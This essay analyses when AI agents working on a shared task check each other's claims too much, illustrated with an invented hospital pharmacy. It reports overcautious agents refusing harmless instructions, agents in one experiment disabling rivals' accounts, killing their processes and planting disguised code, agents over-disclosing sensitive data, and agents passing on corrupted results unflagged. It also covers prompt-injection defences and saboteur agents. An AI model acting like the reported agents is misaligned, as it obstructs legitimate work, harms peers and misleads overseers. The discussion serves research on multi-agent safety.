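# Safety costs of residual distrust between AI agents that act in good faith

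## Partial trust between agents that mean well

Residual distrust between AI agents is caution that one agent shows towards another beyond what the other's errors justify, when both work on the same task and neither means harm. An *agent* here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages, with some freedom to choose its actions. Developers now run such agents in groups. For example, an OpenAI beta feature lets one root agent spawn a tree of subagents, and the agents coordinate by messaging and waiting. An agent's *peers* are the other agents working on the same task. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

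*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and affect each other through messages or a shared environment. Private information makes trust necessary, because an agent that can't see everything its peers see has to decide whether to act on their *claims*, which are statements about the world or about their own work.

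Present agents are not especially good at this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents worked together efficiently as long as they could treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They struggled when the other agent was a long-lived peer with its own goals and there was no clear hierarchy to determine who decided.

### A pharmacy with two agents

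In this invented example, a hospital pharmacy runs two agents bought from different suppliers. The record agent can open patient records and checks each prescription against the patient's allergies, other medicines, kidney function and weight. The order agent places the medicine orders. It can see stock, prices and delivery times, but the hospital has blocked its access to patient records for privacy. Both agents have the same principal, the pharmacy.

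When the record agent writes that a patient has no penicillin allergy on file, the order agent cannot open the record itself. It can place the order based on the message, or it can first ask the pharmacist on duty to open the record and confirm. Asking the pharmacist is a *check*, an action that uses time or other resources to test a peer's claim before anyone relies on it.

*Trust* means acting on a peer's claim without checking it. If the order agent thanks the record agent for its careful work but then messages the pharmacist to check the claim, it has not trusted the claim. *Good faith* is an agent's intention to serve the shared task without misleading or harming its peers. A record agent that mixes up two patients with the same surname by mistake still acts in good faith. An auditor can apply the term by checking whether the agent's instructions and conduct are directed at the shared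 task and whether its messages match the information it had, without needing a theory of machine minds.

*Calibrated checking* means checking a peer only when the expected harm avoided outweighs the downsides of the check, given the peer's true error rate (the formula is under "How much checking is right"). *Residual distrust* is caution towards a good-faith peer beyond that level. *Over-trust* is the opposite error, relying on claims that the agent should have checked.

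Over-trust is a significant risk that any attempt to reduce distrust has to account for. Anthropic had a listener agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lying rate rose, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models on the routing task fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a stronger model, stayed near 85%.

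Anthropic argues against making every agent more suspicious, because in a companion experiment groups of agents often trusted too little and failed to act on a fact that only one member held. Lowering trust uniformly helps against a liar but hurts when only one honest agent knows a fact. This is a good argument against a uniform level of trust, but it does not apply to calibrated checking, where trust varies with the peer and the claim.

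### What residual distrust is easily mistaken for

Suppose the pharmacy's log shows that the order agent asked the pharmacist to confirm forty "no penicillin allergy" claims in a week, and that all forty were right. This looks like residual distrust, but the checks may still have been warranted. Whether a claim deserves a check depends on the error rate and the stakes beforehand, not on whether the claim turns out to be right.

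The order agent may also be incompetent. Suppose the record agent writes "NKDA", a common abbreviation for "no known drug allergies", and the order agent doesn't recognise this as an answer and asks the pharmacist. If the requests stop once someone changes the template to spell the phrase out, the cause was not distrust, because a distrustful agent would have kept asking.

Or the two agents may have conflicting goals. Suppose the pharmacy has told the order agent to limit spending on a costly antibiotic and the record agent to get every patient the first-choice drug. The order agent delays the orders and keeps asking for more justification. It would do the same even if it could read the patient's record, because the spending instruction is causing the delay, rather than any doubt about the claim.

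Conflicting goals need extra care because they can create distrust. Anthropic asked three instances of the same model to migrate a shared piece of software from Python, each to a different programming language, and did not at first tell them about each other. In all the models tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Better-calibrated trust would not have removed the conflict between the agents' goals, but the agents were wrong to infer malice. In the successful runs, they ended the conflict by recognising that the others had simply received different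 instructions.

Finally, some caution is justified. On the night when the hospital moves its records to a new system, allergy lists load late, and an empty list can mean either "no allergies" or "not loaded yet". The record agent makes more errors, even though it is acting in good faith. The order agent is right to check every allergy claim until morning, and would be over-trusting if it checked none. If it is still checking every claim a month later, when the lists are loading properly, its caution has become residual distrust.

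### How a waste of time becomes a danger

Needless checks often just use some computing and some of the pharmacist's time, and they add a little protection in return. If the order agent seeks confirmation for next week's restocking of saline, the pharmacy loses two minutes and nobody is harmed. That loss is an efficiency cost, whereas a *safety cost* is harm, or added risk of harm, to people or systems.

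An unnecessary check becomes dangerous most directly through delay. A patient with a bloodstream infection needs an antibiotic now, and the record agent has correctly cleared it, but the order sits in the pharmacist's queue. The same check would have been a small waste on the saline order, but here it is dangerous because it delays urgent treatment.

Residual distrust can also cause harm by using up the time available for checks. Suppose the pharmacist can answer twelve requests an hour, and the pharmacy lets unanswered requests lapse after fifteen minutes, at which point the order goes ahead on the record agent's approval. In the first forty minutes of the shift, the order agent asks the pharmacist to confirm twelve routine orders. Then an order arrives for a child's dose that looks large. The record agent has approved it using a weight that a nurse entered in pounds instead of kilograms.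 The order agent asks for a check, as it should, but the request lapses and the order goes through. An auditor who looked only at this order would blame over-trust or the lapse rule, and would miss the twelve earlier requests that had taken up the pharmacist's time.

Needless checks can also make people less careful with the checks that matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, warns that agents that ask users to confirm trivial actions may teach them to confirm everything automatically. A pharmacist who has approved forty requests in a row is likely to read the next one less closely, though the log would still show a check.

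The number of needless checks in a deployment is by itself a poor measure of how much they reduce safety, because the harm depends on what each check delayed or displaced.

### Where distrust of a harmless peer comes from

Some of it comes straight from the prompt. A developer who has read about attacks on agents adds a line such as "an attacker may control other agents, so verify what they tell you". The line applies equally to every peer on every day, so it cannot follow anyone's actual error rate. (The consensus experiment under "Agents that wait for each other's proof" tests a warning of this kind.)

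The developer has reasons to limit trust between agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that agents that are individually safe can form an unsafe system, and that malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent. They want designers of agent systems to move, as cybersecurity did, from cleaning up after attacks towards default-deny (refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted), least privilege (give each part only the access its job requires) and zero trust (grant no part access merely because it is inside the network). They also say their field has to study the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination.

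These principles mostly govern what an agent can access, though, not what it should believe. The hospital applied least privilege when it closed the patient records to the order agent, and it could do so without judging whether the record agent's claims are true. But the restriction made the order agent more dependent on those claims. A designer who restricts agents' access and also tells them to doubt each other makes it harder for them both to look up information themselves and to rely on each other for it.

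Training may be a second cause. Developers train models to resist manipulation, which often takes the form of an urgent claim that the model cannot verify. OpenAI gives the example of a claim that thousands will die unless the model complies, and wants its models not to let such pleas from low-ranking sources change how they interpret higher-ranking rules. The record agent's honest message that a patient will deteriorate without tonight's dose takes much the same form.

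Whether resistance to the one also causes doubt about the other is an open question. The CooperBench paper, which tests cooperating coding agents, suggests that something like this may happen. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives some reason to think it could. It states Anthropic's current understanding that training a model in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, though this is a remark about training in general and not evidence about peers.

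Memory can also keep trust too low. Suppose the order agent keeps notes between shifts, and one note reads "record agent missed an allergy, 3 March". The supplier fixes the fault on 5 March, but the note stays. Such notes tend to record the failure and omit the thousand uneventful claims around it, so an agent that consults them underestimates its peer's reliability. Removing the memory doesn't solve the problem, because a peer can then never earn trust. Anthropic describes today's agents as entering the market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

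### Published rules on messages from other agents

The remaining source is the rules that developers write for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) lists three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Anthropic calls an AI agent in the conversation that is none of these a "non-principal agent". Its example is an agent negotiating for the other side, possibly another instance of Claude.

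Claude does not have to follow such an agent's instructions. It should be courteous as long as the other agent is, and should judge from context how to treat it. Suspicion is warranted "if it becomes clear they are being adversarial or behaving with ill intent". Anthropic says that when one Claude directs others, the directing instance counts as an operator or user for its subagents, and what they send back counts as information, not instructions. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of an unreliable website.

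The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. The model's own earlier messages, tool output, and quoted text rank last, with "No Authority". Instructions found in tool output or quoted text "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow", unless a higher-ranking message gives them authority. If such an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask for clarification.

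Under this scheme, a message's authority depends heavily on how the software delivers it. Suppose the order agent runs on an OpenAI model. The record agent's messages carry no authority if the pharmacy's software delivers them as tool output, but they carry the user's authority if it pastes them unquoted into a user message. The programmer who chose between these methods may not have realized that the choice affected trust. Placing a medicine order is also among the most serious side effects an agent can cause, so the advice to seek clarification will produce the most questions about the most important orders, some of which are urgent.

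Neither company tells its models to disbelieve a peer. The rules are about obeying instructions, and "no penicillin allergy on file" is not an instruction. But real messages mix information with instructions, as in "Allergy status confirmed, place the order now." The order agent has to weigh the first half as evidence but does not have to obey the second. It could easily discount the whole message by mistake, particularly when OpenAI's heading for the rule is "Ignore untrusted data by default". The published rules do not ask for this, and it is only a conjecture that models do it.

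Beyond the needless check itself, distrust of a harmless peer can lead to five failures:

- An agent withholds a fact that its peers need, or ignores one that they supply.
- An agent repeats work that a peer has already done, or takes an action that contradicts it.
- Agents fall into deadlock, each waiting for proof that only another waiting agent can supply.
- A warning never reaches a human or supervising agent with the authority to decide, because a peer discounts it on the way.
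- A handoff fails, and unfinished work or the responsibility for it gets lost between one agent and the next.

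## How much checking is right

An auditor can't call a check excessive without a standard for how much checking the deployment needed. To set one, the auditor compares the cost of a check with the harm it prevents on average. This takes four numbers for each kind of claim:

- p, the chance that the claim is wrong
- d, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong claim
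- c, the cost of the check, including any harm from the delay

L and c have to be in the same unit, and money will usually do.

If the agent acts without checking, its expected loss is p × L. If it checks, it pays c whatever happens, and it still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability p × (1 − d). So checking is the better choice when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L. This simplifies to:

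p × d × L > c

The agent should therefore check when p is above the threshold p* = c / (d × L).

Suppose the record agent claims that a patient has no penicillin allergy, and that giving penicillin when this claim is false does an average harm, L, of 10,000. A pharmacist who opens the record catches the error nine times in ten, so d is 0.9. The pharmacist's time and the delay to the patient together come to 90 in the same units. The threshold is 90 / (0.9 × 10,000), or 0.01, so the order agent should check allergy claims if more than one in a hundred is wrong.

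The threshold depends on the claim as well as on the peer. If acting on a wrong claim about saline stock loses only 50, the threshold is 2, and since no probability exceeds 1, no error rate could justify the check. If a patient with a bloodstream infection is waiting and the delay raises c to 900, the threshold rises to 0.1. The order agent could therefore be right to check one of the record agent's claims and wrong to check the next, even if the record agent is equally reliable on both.

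### When a wrong belief costs something

Suppose the order agent believes that 5% of allergy claims are wrong, when the true figure is 0.2%. It expects each check to save 450, so it spends 90 on each one. In fact each check saves only 0.002 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 18, for a net loss of 72.

A wrong belief does no damage, though, unless it falls on the other side of the threshold from the truth:

| Believed p | True p | Agent checks | Right choice | Loss per claim |
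|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | Yes | Don't check | 72 |
| 0.009 | 0.002 | No | Don't check | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes | Check | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | No | Check | 360 |

An agent that overestimates its peer's error rate more than fourfold (0.009 against 0.002) behaves the same as a well-informed agent, so the auditor only has to establish which side of the threshold the true rate is on. If the pharmacy reviews 300 randomly chosen allergy claims and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.01. The sample has to be random because the claims the order agent chose to check may be the doubtful ones. The pharmacy can estimate d by putting known errors into test records and counting how many the pharmacist finds.

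Real deployments often offer several checks at different costs. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) derive a similar rule for this case: a stronger check has to justify its extra cost by the extra errors it catches. Suppose the pharmacist can also glance at the allergy banner on the screen, which costs 20 and catches 60% of errors. The glance is worth making once p exceeds 0.0033. Replacing it with the full check costs another 70 and catches another 30% of errors, which is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.023. If an order agent demanded full checks at an error rate of 0.015, it would look reasonable by the simple threshold, but the extra errors caught would not justify the extra cost.

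Anand and Singh's rule also discounts the value of checking what an agent receives, because such a check can't repair mistakes the agent then makes itself. If the order agent spoils 10% of orders through its own errors, a check on the record agent's claims is worth 10% less. They tested this on synthetic data and present it as an analysis of a model, not as evidence about deployed agents.

### A full queue

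So far, a needless check has wasted at most the time it took, because the pharmacist had time to spare. When the queue is full, a check also means missing any errors the pharmacist would have caught in that time.

In the earlier example, twelve routine requests crowded out a check on a child's dose. If that dose had a 5% chance of being wrong, with the same d and L as before, checking it would have saved 450, while the routine check saved 18. Doing the needless routine check instead therefore lost 432, six times what it wastes on a quiet afternoon. When the pharmacist's time is limited, the pharmacy should rank the possible checks by p × d × L − c per minute of that time, and do them in that order until the time runs out.

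It isn't always obvious which claims to check first. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the results for nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a bad document they all rely on, makes most of them wrong together. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can overrule the majority, but only in about a quarter of cases.

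Whether checking close votes beats checking at random depends on how often the shared failure makes each worker wrong. At 80%, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for random checks and 11.57% for no checks. At 90%, it leaves 9.98% wrong, which is worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Ranking the checks by expected gain lowers the error rate in this second case to 6.73%. That policy starts with the unanimous votes, because 24% of them are now wrong.

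Agreement between agents is poor evidence of a low error rate if they all read the same source. If a second agent at the pharmacy confirms the record agent's claim by reading the same allergy list, the order agent learns very little about whether the list is right.

### Checks that share the fault

The same problem can affect the check itself. In Krishnamaneni's model, if the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checks. The best of the policies compared checked only the 8% of cases with the closest votes and left 10.39% of verdicts wrong.

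In the threshold formula, a check that shares the fault has a d near zero for that fault, so it isn't worth doing however doubtful the claim is. On the night the hospital moves its records, if the pharmacist opens the same half-loaded record, the same empty allergy list appears, and the check takes time and catches nothing. The pharmacist has to look in the old system or ring the ward instead.

Often nobody knows that a check has stopped working. Anand and Singh consider an agent that has an automated test, which uses few resources but may have degraded unnoticed, and an independent reviewer, which uses more. Once the agent is confident enough that the test has degraded, it should stop using it. It should switch to the reviewer only if the errors the reviewer catches justify the extra resources. Otherwise it should not check at all. So an agent can have good reason to be suspicious and still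 be wrong to check, if the available checks are bad enough or use too many resources.

### False alarms

Checks can also reject true claims. Suppose the pharmacist misreads an old note in 2% of records where there is no allergy, and each time the patient gets a less effective antibiotic, at a cost of 2,000. This adds about 40 to the average cost of a check and moves the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.014.

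False alarms matter much more when an automatic filter screens every message. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a filter that uses the model's internal attention patterns to score messages between agents for untrustworthiness, and blocks those with high scores. They set each cut-off to maximise the share of bad messages blocked minus the share of good messages blocked. This gives the two shares equal weight, which is sensible if good and bad messages are about equally common and blocking a good one does as much harm as letting a bad one through.

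In most good-faith deployments, bad messages are rare. In a pharmacy where one claim in 500 is wrong, a filter that blocks 90% of wrong claims and only 5% of right ones would block 18 wrong claims and 499 right ones out of 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the losses from accepting a wrong claim and from blocking a right one, which the cut-off does not account for. He and colleagues do, though, describe their criterion as an example to adapt to each deployment.

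### Letting checks fall as a record builds

The threshold treats each claim in isolation, but the order agent deals with the record agent thousands of times and can learn from experience. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring, so an agent trusts its partner more when it spends fewer resources checking what the partner did. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it applies to any kind of agent.

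They model this as a repeated game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly at the other's expense). A player must pay a fee to see what the partner did. Under their trust-based strategy, a player starts by monitoring every round. Once the partner's observed cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds and monitors only at random. If a random check reveals a defection, the player monitors every round for the rest of the game.

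An order agent that checked the first 50 of 1,000 allergy claims and then one in twenty of the rest would make about 98 checks instead of 1,000.

Perret and colleagues let strategies compete, with players copying those that earned more. Without mistakes, the trust-based strategy increased cooperation most where defecting was very tempting, and least in coordination games, where neither player gains by defecting on a cooperative partner. When players made honest mistakes at a moderate rate, the strategy helped in coordination games too. Two players who copy each other's last move can start retaliating after a single mistake, but a player who isn't checking misses most mistakes and keeps cooperating. Good-faith agents that sometimes err most closely resemble players in coordination games with mistakes.

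The analogy has limits because a player loses only one round to an unnoticed slip, while an unnoticed allergy error can injure a patient. The pharmacy therefore can't rely on overlooking mistakes. The strategy is also too harsh for agents that act in good faith. If the order agent checks everything permanently after one honest mistake by the record agent, the strategy itself has created residual distrust. The order agent would do better to restart the count and let the record agent regain its trust.

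Spot-checks are still worthwhile when the record agent's error rate is well below the threshold, because without them the order agent would never find out that the rate had risen. An auditor should treat a modest rate of random spot-checks as calibrated, since they also avoid harm from later errors that would have gone unnoticed.

Spot checks are slow to reveal a small change in the error rate. If the record agent started getting every claim wrong, an order agent that checked one claim in twenty would catch an error after about 22 claims. If an update raised the error rate from 0.2% to 5%, the first caught error would take about 440 claims on average, and most of the wrong claims would have gone through by then. The pharmacy should therefore bring back full checking for a while after anything that might alter the error rate, such as a new model version or record system.

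### Distrust as insurance

A serious objection is that nobody can know in advance that a peer acts in good faith. Its supplier may have shipped it with a fault, or an attacker may have taken control of it. Some checks that look wasteful may therefore be worthwhile as insurance, even when they find nothing wrong.

The arithmetic partly supports the objection. When a pharmacist is free, a needless allergy check wastes at most 90, while skipping the check on a claim that is certainly false loses 8,910. Suppose a sound record agent is wrong 0.2% of the time and a compromised one is wrong half the time. The average error rate then exceeds the 1% threshold once the chance of compromise exceeds 1.6%. Above that, the order agent should check every allergy claim, even though the record agent is harmless in most such deployments.

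Experiments also show that agents can be too credulous. Anthropic's experiment with four scouts, one of which lied, compared the listener with two simple policies. One trusted every report and averaged them, and the other excluded the liar as soon as its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. Across four scenarios, newer models recovered more of the accuracy lost by trusting everyone than older models did.

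This is good evidence that unwarned agents can miss a liar, but weaker evidence about the value of checks that take substantial time or effort. The reports overlapped, so the listener could compare them with almost no effort. A quarter of the sources were also bad, so an agent that followed the threshold rule would have checked a great deal. The order agent, by contrast, has only one source on a patient's allergies, and comparing that source with anything else takes the pharmacist's time.

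Trust can also lead an agent to reveal too much. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave one agent sensitive information and had another ask it for help with a task that required little or none of that information. They set the holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 situations. When trust rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of conversations in which the holder disclosed more than the task needed rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model, and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

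These figures probably overstate the effect of trust. Xu and colleagues' trust setting also loosened the limits on disclosure and allowed more detail, so part of the rise comes from the experiment's design. They report that trust also made the tasks succeed more often, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-disclosure rates, so the benefit is unclear.

Their results also suggest that there are better remedies than more suspicion. Over-disclosure was more common when the request was urgent or unexpected (0.41) than when the other agent was openly impersonating someone (0.20). A holder that watched only for signs of hostility would miss many of these cases. Restricting what the holder can disclose, as the hospital did when it closed patient records to the order agent, works whether or not the holder suspects its peer.

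### What the insurance costs

Checking can protect a team from a bad member, but it takes effort whether or not there is one. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured both effects in 720 episodes of a cooking game, in which four agents running the same model prepare and serve soups against the clock. In some teams, one agent had hidden instructions to behave badly about 30% of the time while chatting cooperatively. The other agents received one of two prompts. The weaker prompt told them to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate. The stronger one also told them to identify who was causing the breakdown and to address that agent directly.

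The stronger prompt raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 against the hardest saboteur to deal with, which slowed everyone else down by leaving ingredients in inconvenient places, and from 5.0 to 6.5 against an agent that took over its teammates' jobs. It made no significant difference against an agent that promised one thing and did another. But in teams with no bad member, it lowered output from 8.0 soups to 5.0. The agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

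On these numbers, the stronger prompt is worth using only if at least 59% of teams contain the hardest saboteur. If the three kinds of bad teammate are equally common, at least 73% of teams must contain one, and hardly any deployment is that hostile. These break-even figures are rough, partly because the gain against the hardest saboteur is uncertain. Heo and colleagues elsewhere report that those teams averaged 4.7 soups across all three kitchen layouts under the weaker prompt, almost as many as under the stronger one. Soup counts also measure output rather than safety.

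Suspicion didn't reliably lead to a fix, either. Someone named the hardest saboteur in 97% of the episodes that included it, but in only 31% did anyone name it and describe what had gone wrong in the same message. Teams recovered better when they did both. In terms of the threshold, the agents were putting effort into checks with a low d.

The idea that defences make agents less cooperative goes back at least to Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that could spread to the rest and lead to physical damage. They tested two defences, a general warning in each agent's prompt and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses the instruction, and an active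 version, in which it also tries to stop the instruction from spreading. In 5,400 separate trials, they counted how many harmless but unusual instructions the agents followed.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
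| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The passive warning prevented about 10 more harmful outcomes per 100 attacks but led agents to refuse about 35 more harmless instructions per 100. The effect varied greatly between models. With the active warning, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o resisted every attack but followed only 17% of the harmless instructions, down from 92%.

The vaccines protected agents about as well as the warnings did, or better in the active version, and the agents remained as cooperative as before. So greater security does not have to reduce cooperation by a fixed amount. Much of the loss came from telling agents to be suspicious in general without showing them what a suspicious message looks like.

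The measurement is early and indirect. It involved one laboratory, one type of attack, and models from 2024 or earlier. Willingness to follow odd instructions is only a proxy for cooperation, and it differs from accepting a peer's factual claims.

Later work also finds trade-offs between security and performance. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences within one test framework and found that none worked against every attack tested. Defences that inspect each action cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points on a coding task, but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. A deployment can therefore lose performance to a defence that doesn't cover the threat it faces.

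### Estimating the real threat

The insurance argument is right to include the chance of compromise, but the threshold rule already counts it in p. If an order agent checks every allergy claim because there is a 3% chance that someone has tampered with the record agent, its checks are calibrated. Residual distrust is only the caution that remains after the auditor has allowed for the deployment's real threat level. If the chance of compromise is one in ten thousand, the insurance argument can't justify the same checks.

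The threat level is much harder to estimate than an ordinary error rate. A long clean record shows that the record agent seldom makes honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence against compromise. Perret and colleagues include a strategy that cooperates until its partner stops monitoring and defects from then on, so its record is perfect until monitoring stops. An attacker could also choose the claims that do the most damage, which would raise L as well as p.

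Figures from other deployments are also of limited use. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a LessWrong post on experiments with six models, reports that a model that refused a harmful task could carry it out when only the arrangement of the agents changed. The safest arrangement in one environment was the riskiest in another, and a system's task performance did not predict how easily someone could misuse it.

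An auditor can still work with a range. Suppose the pharmacy's security staff put the chance that the record agent is compromised between 0.1% and 5%. With the error rates used above, p then lies between 0.0025 and 0.027. The threshold for allergy claims, 0.01, falls inside that range, so the auditor can't call those checks excessive. For a claim about a mild drug interaction, where acting on an error would lose only 2,000, the threshold is 0.05. That is above the whole range, so if the order agent routinely does more than an occasional spot-check of such claims, the auditor can call the extra checking residual distrust without settling how likely an attack is.

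## Measuring how far one agent trusts another

An auditor can use the threshold to determine how much a claim should be checked. To find residual distrust, the auditor also has to measure how much the agent actually checks, and whether its peer's record affects that amount.

### Asking the agent

The cheapest method would be to ask the order agent whether it trusts the record agent. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether such answers agree with behaviour. They paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) and tried to build one copy's trust in the other. They used 24 variants of small talk, prewritten friendly conversations, and system prompts describing an existing relationship. They then measured trust in three ways:

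- A questionnaire from psychology asked the model 18 questions, for example whether its partner was dependable.
- In investment games, the model decided how much of a budget to hand to its partner. In the classic trust game, the amount triples on the way and the partner chooses how much to give back.
- In persuasion tests, the partner argued against the model's answer to a contentious question, and the experimenters recorded whether the model changed its answer. The argument was the same whatever had gone before.

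All the strategies made the models easier to persuade, but the variants that raised questionnaire scores most did not change behaviour most. Questionnaire scores had correlations of −0.04 to −0.54 with investments and 0.13 to −0.34 with persuasion. The investment games did not predict persuasion either.

These correlations show that neither a questionnaire nor a trust game can replace observing what an agent does. They compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models that are now old, so they don't show that an agent that claims more trust in a peer will check it more. Changing one's mind about a contentious question is also different from acting on a claim about a patient's record.

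The best case for asking agents directly comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models specific questions about how they would approach a task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), which depends heavily on the immediate prompt. Asking in the same conversation also changed some of the models' behaviour, so an auditor who questions a working agent may alter the behaviour they want to measure.

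Answers to broader questions predict behavior less well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about their own habits, such as refusing too often. The models' answers correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

An agent's reasoning does not reliably show how far it trusts another agent. In the experiments in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents received corrupted results from tools and subagents. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. An auditor who searched the logs for expressions of doubt would count these cases as distrust, even though the agents had relied on the result.

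### The escape-room game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, instead measures trust by how much an agent spends on checking. Four agents, A to D, have to escape together by entering a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins, and in each round it chooses one of three actions:

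- Verify: it pays one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solves it. If it gets the same answer, it joins the endorsers. If not, its answer appears as a rival to the first, so everyone can see that there is a disagreement.
- Volunteer: it submits a password, using the hidden answers for any parts it hasn't checked. If the password is right, all the surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.
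- Pass: it does nothing.

If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one surviving agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others score zero.

A, B and C run the model under test. D follows a script, and Chen decides in which games its answer is wrong. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong, so they can only infer it when someone else gets a different answer to D's puzzle or when a volunteer dies. A running summary carries what each agent has learned into the next game.

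Some models check often, no matter who they work with. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), for example, ten models almost always tested their own finished work without being told to. To account for this, Chen also ran each model without the summary, for at least 50 separate games. This gives the *no-history baseline*, which is how often the model checks a peer when it remembers no earlier dealings with it.

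Chen compares the number of checks per game and the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle with this baseline. A fall in the number of checks is a sign of trust. A rise in D's share after D has failed means that the agents suspect D in particular.

### Checking a reliable teammate

The table gives the results with no history, with a D that was always right, and with a D that was wrong only in the first of eleven games. The results for the last case include only the games in which D was right.

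| Model | Checks, no history | Checks, reliable D | Checks, one early failure | D's share, no history | D's share, one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.071 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 0.030 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 0.144 | 0.198 |
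| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.256 | 0.217 |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut them by only 8% and still checked almost six times a game, although D was never wrong. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen marks its 41% drop as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix.

Chen argues that the agents made fewer checks because they trusted D and not just to save coins, since the drop depended on D's record. If they had only learned that checks cost coins, they would have cut them just as much when D had failed. They also could not have learned D's answers, because the puzzles changed every game.

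But the number of checks covers the whole team, and most of the fall was in checks on other copies of the same model rather than on D. Multiplying the number of checks by D's share suggests that Opus's checks on D fell from about 1.2 a game to 0.2, which is less than a third of its total fall. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks on D account for only about 5% of the fall, because these models rarely checked D to begin with. Models tended to start with the first two puzzles, and D always had the fourth. So the experiment shows that agents learn to rely on a team that works well, but it is weaker evidence about their trust in any one peer. An auditor interested in one peer should count the checks on that peer separately.

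### After a failure

After D failed early, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more suspicious of D in particular. Nearly half of GPT-5.1's later checks were on D, compared with 7% at baseline. Opus became more suspicious of its teammates in general. It made more checks than it did when D was reliable, and slightly more than half of the increase was in checks on teammates that had never failed.

Chen says the same of Sonnet, but the figures for this condition don't support it. Sonnet made 2.19 checks a game after the early failure and 2.20 with a reliable D, so there was no extra checking to distribute. Sonnet did check more (2.87 times a game) when D failed twice in the middle of a run, after three reliable games.

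The distinction matters for safety because a pharmacist suspicious of every peer spends limited time on those that have given no reason for suspicion, such as a working stock system.

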